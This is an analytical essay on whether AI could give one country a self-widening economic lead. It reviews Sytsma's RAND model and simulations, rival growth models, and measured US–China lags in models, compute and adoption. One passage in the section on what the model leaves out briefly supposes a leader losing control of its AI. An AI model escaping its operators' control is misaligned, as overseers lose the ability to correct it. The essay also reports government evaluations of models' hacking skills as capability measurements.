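Most of the calculations in the previous section fix each country's growth path in advance, so they can't show whether a lead helps the leading country get further ahead. The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds that feedback into a model of two blocs, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do all human work. The leader starts with a temporary first-mover advantage, and the model calculates whether its lead then fades or keeps growing.

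### Three gaps that feed one another

Sytsma tracks the gap between the blocs in three things, plus the income gap that results:

- x is the gap in technology quality, meaning how productive each worker or AI system is.
- z is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour the economy uses for each person.
- h is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply.
- y is the gap in income per person.

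Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Doubling the gap squares the ratio, so a leader that starts twice as rich as the follower is 4 times as rich as the follower after one doubling, 16 times after two and 256 times after three.

Once the head start is over, the gaps change each year as follows:

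change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = λz × z + ρ × x

change in h = λh × h + μ × y

Each of the three λs is the rate at which one gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative λx means the follower copies technology faster than the leader pulls away, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap every five years. The other parameters describe how one gap affects another. β measures how much developers learn from AI in use, ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use, and μ measures how much of any extra income goes into hardware.

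A bloc can't run more AI than its hardware allows. If z exceeds h, a further term pulls z back down. The equation for technology then uses h instead of z, because developers learn nothing from AI that isn't running.

Half of the simulations include a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories. If investors respond at once, a leader whose technology and deployment together make it twice as productive is also twice as rich. If they respond slowly, the leader is only 1.6 times as rich at first. With 10 percent of capital wearing out each year, the shortfall from twice as rich then halves in about ten years. Slow investment delays the income gap, but it can't stop the gap from growing if technology and deployment keep reinforcing each other.

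### Two conditions for a widening gap

If hardware is plentiful and technology leads tend to shrink by themselves, the gap widens when

β × ρ > λx × λz

The lead widens when deployment and learning reinforce each other faster than copying and market saturation erode it. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. The products in the condition come from one pass around the loop between technology and deployment. Ignoring the minus sign, a technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of ρ/λz, and each unit of deployment gap supports a technology gap of β/λx. If the product of these two ratios is more than 1, the gaps grow with each pass.

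If hardware is scarce, the gap widens when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Here the leader spends its extra income on hardware and learns more by running more AI on it. μ also appears on the right because more hardware raises income, which pays for more hardware, so the hardware gap shrinks more slowly.

Sytsma illustrates the model with a few invented cases. In the "scaling wall", progress in AI stalls and copying is fast. In the "stable gap", both copying and feedback are moderate. In the "development flywheel", copying is fast and learning is very strong. The table applies both conditions to each case, with the reinforcing side first.

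| Case | λx, λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 against 0.0625: closes | 0.0005 against 0.06: closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 against 0.0225: widens | 0.01 against 0.015: closes |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 against 0.04: widens | 0.09 against 0.02: widens |

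The stable gap depends on hardware being scarce. When it is scarce, the gap shrinks by about 2 percent a year and takes more than 30 years to halve, so it looks permanent in the 20-year simulations. Under the same parameter values but with enough chips and electricity, the gap would widen by about 13 percent a year. Even with scarce hardware, it would start to widen if μ rose from 0.05 to 0.07.

Scarce hardware also slows the development flywheel but doesn't stop it. The log gap doubles about once a year when hardware is plentiful and about every four and a half years when it is scarce. A chip shortage can therefore give the follower more time even when it can't close the gap.

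In a fourth case, the "intelligence explosion", λx is positive. The leader's better AI helps it improve AI faster than the follower can copy, so the technology gap grows by itself. Both conditions then hold for all the values of the other parameters that Sytsma considers. The self-improving AI discussed earlier is not enough to make λx positive, because the follower's AI may improve itself too. The leader's gains have to outpace both the follower's own research and its copying.

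### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the values at random from wide ranges and calculating the gaps over 20 years. He divided the simulations equally among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and between fast and slow capital investment.

A 24-month head start here means that the gaps between the leader and the follower grow for 24 months for reasons outside the model, such as better research institutions or looser regulation. It does not mean that the follower is two years behind. Such a head start would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's at the highest setting, and 2.7 times as good at the middle setting.

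| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow capital) | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

For an income gap to grow from nothing to 100-fold in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. With a 100-fold gap, a leader that invested a tenth of its income in hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year, if their populations were equal. Population matters because the model measures income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if American income per person were 100 times China's, total American output would be about 25 times China's.

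A longer head start makes the income gap more extreme but hardly changes how often the gap widens. This is because, in the equations, the head start sets the initial size of the gaps but doesn't appear in either condition for them to grow.

In the runs where the gap widens without reaching 100-fold, the leader is on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower after 20 years. Sytsma still counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because he classifies each run by whether its gap is growing. By this measure, about 80 percent of the simulations end in a decisive advantage, but in more than a third of those the leader is only modestly richer.

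### Why the shares are not probabilities

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) have a positive λx. Of the other 82, 80 reach the gap through reinvestment in hardware and two through the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap by itself because a shortage of hardware soon limits the growth of deployment.

Sytsma draws λx uniformly from the range −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values, which make technology leads reinforce themselves, cover 62.5 percent of that range and so come up in about 2,500 runs. A positive λx guarantees that a run diverges. In the other 1,500 or so runs, copying erodes technology leads, as it has in the past. About 56 percent of these converge, 38 percent diverge slowly, and only 5 percent reach a 100-fold gap.

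The main result therefore depends mostly on the probability that technology leads are self-reinforcing. The table shows how the share of 100-fold gaps changes with that probability when everything else is kept as in the simulations.

| Assumed chance that technology leads feed themselves | Share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as simulated) | 51% |

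An analyst can replace the 62.5 percent with their own estimate. Sytsma says the results describe how the model behaves and are not forecasts. The simulations don't support his claim, in an online summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". He bases the claim on the 40 to 60 percent of simulations that reached the threshold, but nearly all of those runs assume a technology lead that grows by itself, for which he says there is no historical precedent.

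### How he chose the upper limit of 0.5

The lower limit for λx comes from studies of how quickly the value of research fades, usually about 15 percent a year. For the upper limit, Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that only the leader has automated AI research and that this makes its software progress m = 4 times as fast. Two further assumptions turn the extra progress into a limit for λx. Half of software progress matters for the economy's technology (s = 0.5), and a quarter of the leader's extra progress survives copying (θ = 0.25). The result is

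λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4 = 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53

which he rounds down to 0.5.

Sytsma cites some evidence for s, work that attributes 40 to 60 percent of recent AI progress to better algorithms, but gives none for θ. If only a tenth of the extra progress survived copying, the upper limit would fall to 0.21, and technology leads would reinforce themselves in 41 percent of draws instead of 62 percent. If half survived, the limit would be above 1.

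The formula also wrongly treats the speed at which a leader with automated research pulls away as independent of the size of its lead. In the model, that speed is λx multiplied by the existing gap. The formula and the model agree only when x, the log gap, is 1, which means the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. If the lead is 10 percent, a λx of 0.5 widens the log gap by only 0.05 in the first year, but the growth then compounds. After 20 years, the ratio between the two countries' technology would have more than 900 digits.

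No real economy could come near that, so results from the upper part of the range show only that the equations have no limit. Putting all such runs in one category, above 100-fold, hides this. The 100-fold threshold is also easy to cross, because a 10 percent technology lead passes it within 20 years if λx is above 0.19, even with no help from deployment or hardware. About three-fifths of the positive values of λx are above 0.19.

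### How much hardware investment the slower route needs

The 80 runs driven by hardware are more useful for judging present policy, because their results hold even if technology spreads to the follower. Sytsma bases some of their inputs on evidence. Data centres take one to five and a half years to build and chip factories two and a half to six and a half, which suggests how fast a follower could close a hardware gap. His range for μ corresponds to annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. The low end is close to world spending on cloud computing in late 2025, about 0.4 percent of world output, and the high end would be similar to wartime mobilisation.

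He has no such evidence for β, which appears in both conditions. He draws it from anywhere between 0 and 1. The hardware condition can instead show how large β would have to be. With the other numbers in the middle of their ranges (λx = −0.15 and λh = −0.235), the gap widens in these cases:

- If AI infrastructure takes 10 percent of GDP, β must be above 0.2.
- If it takes 5 percent, β must be above 0.56.
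- If it takes 0.4 percent, β must be above 8.7, far outside the range.

According to this model, reinvestment could not have created a self-widening lead at 2025 spending levels, but it might if investment rose to several percent of GDP. A government that wanted early warning could track investment as a share of GDP. It would also need to estimate β, for example by checking whether companies with more users improve their models faster than equally well-funded companies with fewer users.

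### Two ways for the follower to respond

Sytsma also tests whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. He takes the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, changes some of their numbers from the point where the gap was fivefold, and continues the simulation from there.

The first policy package, "full-stack denial", is meant to slow both the leader's research and its use of AI, for example by restricting its access to chips, supplies and electricity. At medium strength it cuts β and μ by a fifth, lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02, and increases the effect of hardware shortages. "Ecosystem containment" is meant to limit the leader's foreign sales through technical standards, government purchasing rules and restrictions on suppliers. At medium strength it cuts β by a tenth and ρ by a fifth and lowers λz by 0.02. For both packages, the changes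 are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

| Do technology leads feed themselves? | Policy package | 100-fold gap avoided: weak | Medium | Strong | Average delay if the strong version fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% | 1.3 years |
| Yes | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.1 years |
| No | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% | 6.9 years |
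| No | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% | 1.3 years |

The conditions explain most of this pattern. Containment does little against a lead based on hardware because two of the three numbers it changes, ρ and λz, don't appear in the hardware condition. Denial changes all four numbers in that condition. In the development flywheel with scarce hardware, strong denial lowers the reinforcing side from 0.09 to 0.044 and raises the eroding side from 0.02 to 0.042. The gap still widens, but its doubling time rises from four and a half years to more than a century.

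Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06 against self-feeding technology. Most values between 0 and 0.5 stay positive after such a cut, so the package usually fails. The low success rate therefore depends on how strong Sytsma chose to make the package as well as on how hard an intelligence explosion would be to stop. The figures for the other runs are less precise than they look, because they come from only about 80 simulations.

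He also assumes that the follower can carry out these policies at no cost to itself. A country with a fifth of the leader's income per person might control few of the chips and supplies that the leader needs, and the leader could retaliate. The policies are more like the controls that the United States, the current leader, places on China than like anything China could do in return.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-feeding technology fit this conclusion, since strong denial prevents a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time if it starts early and 12 percent if it starts at a fivefold gap. The hardware runs fit it less well. In those runs, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

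The follower would usually have some time before falling far behind. In the online summary *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run with self-feeding technology takes about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap, though the fastest take three years. The median for the other runs is 14.5 years.

The policy results are also hard to reconcile with RAND's definition of a decisive economic advantage, which requires that the follower have no feasible way to restore the balance. If strong denial prevents 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps that arise without self-feeding technology, most of those leads were not decisive by that definition. The simulation can identify leads that would grow if nobody reacted, which is weaker than showing that a lead is decisive.

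### What the model leaves out

Sytsma keeps λx and the other numbers constant however large the gap becomes, but a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. He acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, many of the diverging runs would settle at a large but finite gap. He also draws each number independently of the others. But if AI technology spreads easily, companies everywhere probably also adopt it quickly. This correlation would make both very fast and very slow convergence more common than in his simulations.

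The assumption that AI can replace all human labour matters more than he suggests. In an appendix, he allows AI and people to be imperfect substitutes and concludes that a decisive advantage could still occur, but he works this out only for an elasticity of substitution above 1. Suppose AI already does ten times as much work as people. At an elasticity of 2, another 1 percent of AI labour raises the total effective labour supply by 0.76 percent. At 0.5, the value used in many of the earlier weak-links calculations, the same formula gives an increase of only 0.09 percent, which shrinks further as AI becomes more plentiful. A lead in deployment would then add little to income, so the leader would have little extra money to spend on hardware.

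In the model, the two blocs don't trade with each other, and there are no other countries that could sell to both or join the weaker side. Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen outside the leading country, which would give the follower income that the model doesn't include. Sytsma notes that imports of AI products could also help the leader, by reducing the follower's reason to develop its own.

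He also assumes that AI systems always do what their operators want. If a leader lost control of its AI, or slowed down to avoid doing so, its economic lead would no longer follow these equations. The model covers only income, so even a 100-fold gap would not by itself show that the leader could coerce anyone.

### A model in which the gap stops growing

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) reaches a much less extreme result because it leaves out the feedback from income to technology. In its model, as in the late-adoption calculation in the previous section, low wages and expensive machines delay automation in poorer countries, which then follow the same path as the richest ones.

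In his central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 percent a year over 15 years, and poorer countries receive the same boost ten years later. The gap caused by the delay grows until year 25 and then stays constant at

e^(B × D) = e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

where B is the increase in the growth rate and D is the delay in years. The ratio compares a poor country that adopts AI late with the same country adopting it at once, so it leaves out the difference in income that already exists.

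If machines eventually took over only three-quarters of the tasks that people do now, growth would reach 12.1 percent and the late adopter would end up 2.7 times poorer instead of almost five times. If they took over half, it would end up 1.8 times poorer. At the central growth rates, a 100-fold gap would require a delay of about 29 years.

The two models also differ on the effect of faster AI progress. In Sytsma's model, it raises the upper limit of λx and so makes a runaway lead more likely. In Latham-Proença's model, it makes machine costs fall faster, which shortens the delay. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the delay would be five years instead of ten, and with the same growth rates the gap would be 2.2-fold.

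According to Latham-Proença, the gap would close if the growth boost were temporary or if the follower later grew faster than the leader, and it would keep widening if growth kept accelerating. Forethought's argument that one country might outgrow the world relies on such continued acceleration. But the model was designed for poor countries, and Latham-Proença counts China as part of the leading group. With a one-year delay, which might be more realistic for China, the formula gives a gap of only 17 percent.

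His model also omits trade and capital flows. Two papers from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cover more of the world economy. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, find that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double its effect in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would probably not fully remove the difference. This implies only a modest divergence in incomes. If AI raised output by 10 percent in rich countries and 4 percent in poor ones, the ratio of their incomes would rise by less than 6 percent.

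In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) add a way for the leader's success to harm the follower directly. Countries that adopt AI early see immediate gains, while late adopters face rising costs of capital, which can slow their growth at first. They expect the divergence to be temporary, though it may last a long time. A higher cost of capital would make it harder for a follower to match the leader's hardware spending, which would strengthen the reinvestment loop in the RAND model.

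### Models of the United States and China

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies as collections of interacting people, companies and AI systems. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI mainly helps people work, thanks to its computing infrastructure, mature technology and business software. Once AI systems produce things independently, growth depends more on how many of them a country has and how capable they are. China advances faster on both measures, which gives it a chance to catch up.

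This seems to contradict the RAND model, in which an early lead compounds because AI replaces people. The two are compatible if China becomes the leader in deployment. Sytsma's equations apply to whichever bloc is ahead, and his online summary suggests that China's ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure at scale could give it an advantage even without the best AI models. The feedback could therefore favour either country, even if America leads in model quality.

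*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) instead examines whether a leading country stays ahead of a follower until it reaches a final level of AI capability. The leader keeps its lead if it reaches that level before the follower could catch up, which depends on how quickly knowledge spreads. In the main version, the paper explicitly assumes that the contest ends as soon as either country reaches the final level, perhaps because the winner then intervenes to stop dangerous development elsewhere.

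Under that assumption, a lead can be decisive even while it shrinks. A country whose lead falls from twelve months to one still wins if it reaches the final level while it is a month ahead. In the RAND simulations, by contrast, a lead can widen for 20 years and leave the leader only 30 percent richer. The size of the gap when the leader can use it, and the time left before its rival catches up, matter more than whether the gap is growing.

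## Measuring how quickly rivals catch up

The models in the previous section assume a rate at which followers catch up, which an analyst can check against how far behind followers are now. A follower can be behind in its best AI models, in the chips and data centres that run them, and in how widely its economy uses AI. In 2026 China was roughly half a year behind the United States in AI models and several years behind in computing power. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI use, but earlier technologies took decades to spread.

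The lag in models matters most if AI does AI research or attacks computer networks, because a small edge in ability could then decide the outcome. Once AI can do ordinary work, computing power matters more, because it limits how many AI workers a country can run. A country that stole the best American model would have no lag in models, but with a sixteenth of America's computing power it could run only a sixteenth as many copies. How much a country uses AI determines when its output rises. People often mistakenly quote the lag in models, which is the easiest to measure, as if it also covered computing power and use.

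### How far behind the best models are

Most comparisons between American and Chinese models also compare closed models with open-weight ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open and that the leading American ones are closed, but Alibaba keeps some Qwen models closed and OpenAI has released an open model.

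Two government bodies also publish measurements. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills and reports results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The newest figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists Epoch's findings with their dates.

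| Comparison | Source | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, general ability | Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open) behind American models, five fields | CAISI | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Open behind closed models, general ability | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open) behind closed models, hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
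| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open) behind closed models, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The AISI range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the same attack than a model that was already seven months old and had not been the best of its time, so its lag was longer than the range.

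For most of 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. But GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before April 2026, when two American models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, but it does not suggest that the gap kept narrowing.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, looks much closer to the leading American models on some tests than on others. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, says that Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. In the magazine's own test, seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most got every function working. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5. Because most models passed, the test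 could compare their prices but not their best abilities. The Decoder reports that when British and American government testers set Kimi K3 much harder hacking problems, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent. Converting that figure into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. Differences in scores also shrink as models approach the maximum, even if one model still fails much more often than another. For example, a model that scores 94 percent fails twice as often as one that scores 97 percent.

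### How researchers compute a lag

Epoch AI's four-month figure is the average lag across every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI identified the best open model available by then, found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days since that date.

The estimated lag depends on which US model a Chinese model is matched with. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5. Matching Kimi with GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, while matching it with Gemini gives five. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each side's releases and measure the distance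 between the lines. CAISI also fits trend lines.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It was five months on the day Kimi K2.6 was released, but more than six by 28 May, because five weeks had passed without a better open model. AISI compares release dates, which gives the lag at its shortest, while Epoch AI's daily average includes the wait for the next open model.

Epoch AI's test for catching up is generous. It repeatedly recalculates the scores from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the measured lag from four months to six. The average difference in scores also supports a longer lag. It was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.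 Six months is therefore a better single estimate of the lag in general ability than four.

Public tests also understate how far followers lag, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests that developers outside CAISI could not practise on and found a lag of eight months.

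CAISI also expresses the eight-month gap as a difference in ability, which makes it look much larger. It rates each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale, and the difference between the two ratings determines the model's chance of success. Every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are higher by a factor of 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

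### Reading public releases as the true frontier

All these measurements compare models that the public can use. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, which makes nine months in total. The two months are the writer's own estimate. The article credits the other seven to Epoch AI, so they do not independently confirm its result.

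yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows a related mistake. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model on the market already scored 60. The 3.4 months describe how long ago a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, and give no information about how long an open model will take to reach 60.

### From months to output

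The table applies the earlier delay calculation to the measured lags in models. In that calculation, the leader's advantage is the factor by which the leader grows during the delay.

| Lag | Growth of 3% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open behind closed) | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 16 |
| 7 months (Chinese behind American) | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 128 |
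| 9 months (allowing for unreleased models) | 1.02 | 1.22 | 1.68 | 512 |

At 30 percent growth, even a nine-month lag makes the leader's economy only 22 percent larger than it would be without the lag. Other differences between the two countries could easily outweigh that. A lag of this size becomes decisive only if output doubles in months, and Binder's estimates for factories and robots are much slower. The calculation also assumes that the follower has enough chips and adopts AI just as quickly, neither of which can be inferred from the lag in models.

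The gap in ability between two countries can grow even if the time lag between them stays constant. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete doubles every four months, and the follower stays four months behind. When the leader's AI can do a task that takes a person one day, the follower's can do one that takes half a day. A year later, the figures are eight days and four, so the difference has grown from half a day to four days. If progress then speeds up and the doubling time falls to two months, the same four-month lag means that the leader's AI can do tasks four times as long as the follower's, instead of twice as long.

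If progress slows, a follower can stay seven months behind while the difference becomes too small to matter. An analyst should therefore record both the lag in months and the gap in scores. Epoch AI's study of January 2023 to October 2025 found that open models lagged by three months, with an average gap of about 7 points. Its study of early 2026 found a lag of four months and a gap of about 8 points. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the method.

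### The lag in computing power

According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of known AI computing capacity in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of about five to one. But Epoch AI counts chips by location rather than by user. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, and an American company can build a data centre in the Gulf.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same factor as a ratio between the two countries, which is a different quantity. The ratio between laboratories is the relevant one for model development, but an analyst studying the use of AI workers across an economy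 needs the national total.

The ratio between two countries' computing power can be converted into a lag in years if the leader's growth rate is known. If the leader's computing power triples every year, a follower with a sixteenth as much is where the leader was about two and a half years ago. If it doubles every year, the follower is four years behind. To close that gap in five years while the leader kept doubling, the follower would have to multiply its own computing power by about 3.5 every year.

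Chinese models are much closer than that, partly because ability rises slowly with computing power. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, should give a lead of about 13 months, which is a little over three months per doubling. Chinese laboratories also narrow the gap through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. IFP estimates that this recovers about six and a half months, leaving a lag of about six and a half months, close to the measured one. The agreement is encouraging, but evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP had to rely on cases such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.

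### What export controls do, and how long it takes to build

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced chip-printing machines there. Washington relaxed the chip rules somewhat in January 2026, when it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best, case by case. But by the end of the year, ChinaTalk expected that Chinese laboratories might soon lose access to the chips they rent abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

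IFP's figures suggest that nine months is plausible. If tighter controls halved the computing power of Chinese laboratories, the American lead would grow by about three months, or about six weeks if distillation still recovered half the lead. The effect on the number of AI workers would be much larger, because half the chips can run only half as many copies of the same model. Export controls therefore limit the amount of AI work China can do more than the quality of its models.

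How quickly a follower could catch up depends on whether it can buy chips. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips at a site in Memphis in 122 days. TSMC took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona chip plant, in May 2020, to volume production in late 2024. TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed, whereas China would also have to develop the machines it cannot buy. The Arizona plant fits Sytsma's range for chip plants, while the Memphis site, which used an existing building, was faster than his range for data centres.

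China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and some analysts expect that to decide the race. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and that electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. Qian makes a similar case about talent, noting that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

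Her argument is convincing for frontier models over the next few years, but it applies less well to an industrial explosion. Robot factories, steelworks and mines need far more electricity than chips do, and new power stations take years to build. A country that starts with twice as much electricity would have a real advantage at that stage, if its AI were good enough to run the factories.

### The lag in use

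In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past shifts in economic power depended less on which country invented a technology than on which adopted it most widely. He contrasts this with the common view that countries rise by dominating the newest industries.

| Period | Dominance in new industries | Technology that spread widely | Ding's explanation of the outcome |
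|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Britain in cotton textiles | Iron machinery | Britain had many mechanics who could adapt machines to other industries; France had better elite schools but fewer such people |
| About 1870–1914 | Germany in chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States trained mechanical engineers in large numbers and overtook Britain |
| About 1960–2000 | Japan in consumer electronics and memory chips | Computers | The United States trained more software engineers and spread computers further, and Japan never overtook it |

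Japan is the most useful case for judging claims about AI. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power because its companies dominated important products. If Ding is right, this was the wrong measure. By the same reasoning, a seven-month lead in models would matter less than the number of engineers, managers and nurses who can put AI to work. Ding has found that China ranks much lower on measures of diffusion than innovation, so his theory doesn't automatically imply an advantage for the follower.

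Ding bases a general theory on only three cases, and in each of them people had to learn how to install and adapt the new machines. AI that could do this itself would remove much of the need for the skilled workforce that is central to his explanation. The follower countries in his cases could also buy or copy the inventions they needed. If a leader kept its best AI to itself, invention would matter more than it did in any of those cases.

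The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but less than 20 years for personal computers. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poorer countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich countries do but use them much less intensively. The date of first use is therefore a poor guide to when a technology will affect output.

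Even in the leading country, a new technology can take decades to come into wide use. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. By 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they gained much from the motors.

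Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect something similar for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Only the first advances as fast as AI research. Hospitals, banks and courts have to test products, assign responsibility for mistakes and change how people work. One of their examples is a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that American hospitals bought from the software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

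They also question adoption figures that count anyone who has tried a chatbot. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of all working hours. Adoption by firms is also still limited, at about 22 percent in July 2026.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI could bypass the organisations that adopt it slowly. A new company made up mostly of AI systems would have no old habits to change and could take customers from firms that did. This is plausible in software and advertising, where anyone can start a business, but much less so for hospitals and electricity grids, where newcomers need licences and expensive buildings. The argument is therefore strong for the next ten years or so and for regulated industries, but weaker for an economy with robots that could build new factories for themselves.

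Slow adoption gives the follower a chance to overtake the leader. Suppose AI needs 15 years to spread through the leading economy, and the follower starts seven months later but needs only 12 years. The follower would finish more than two years ahead. This could happen, because the United States leads in building models but trails the United Arab Emirates in using them. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 64 percent in the Emirates.

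### Withheld models and the end of copying

Followers have caught up so far partly because they could see and use the best models. *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht's essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues that this access is ending. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model only to selected organisations in the United States, and the American government intervened when the company wanted to extend access. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start in using the best model. An executive order later gave the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to new frontier models.

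By the delay calculation, a two-month lag at 30 percent annual growth is worth 4.5 percent of output, and that percentage stays the same as long as growth is steady. If a company needs two years to bring a new material into production, a rival that discovers it two months later loses little. Leicht thinks the effects of a permanent two-month lag "could quickly compound", but that would require growth to accelerate, or the first user to gain something that the second cannot get later, such as a patent or a dominant market share.

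His argument about contests between AI systems is more convincing. In hacking or financial trading, no fixed level of ability is enough, because the outcome depends on whose AI is better.

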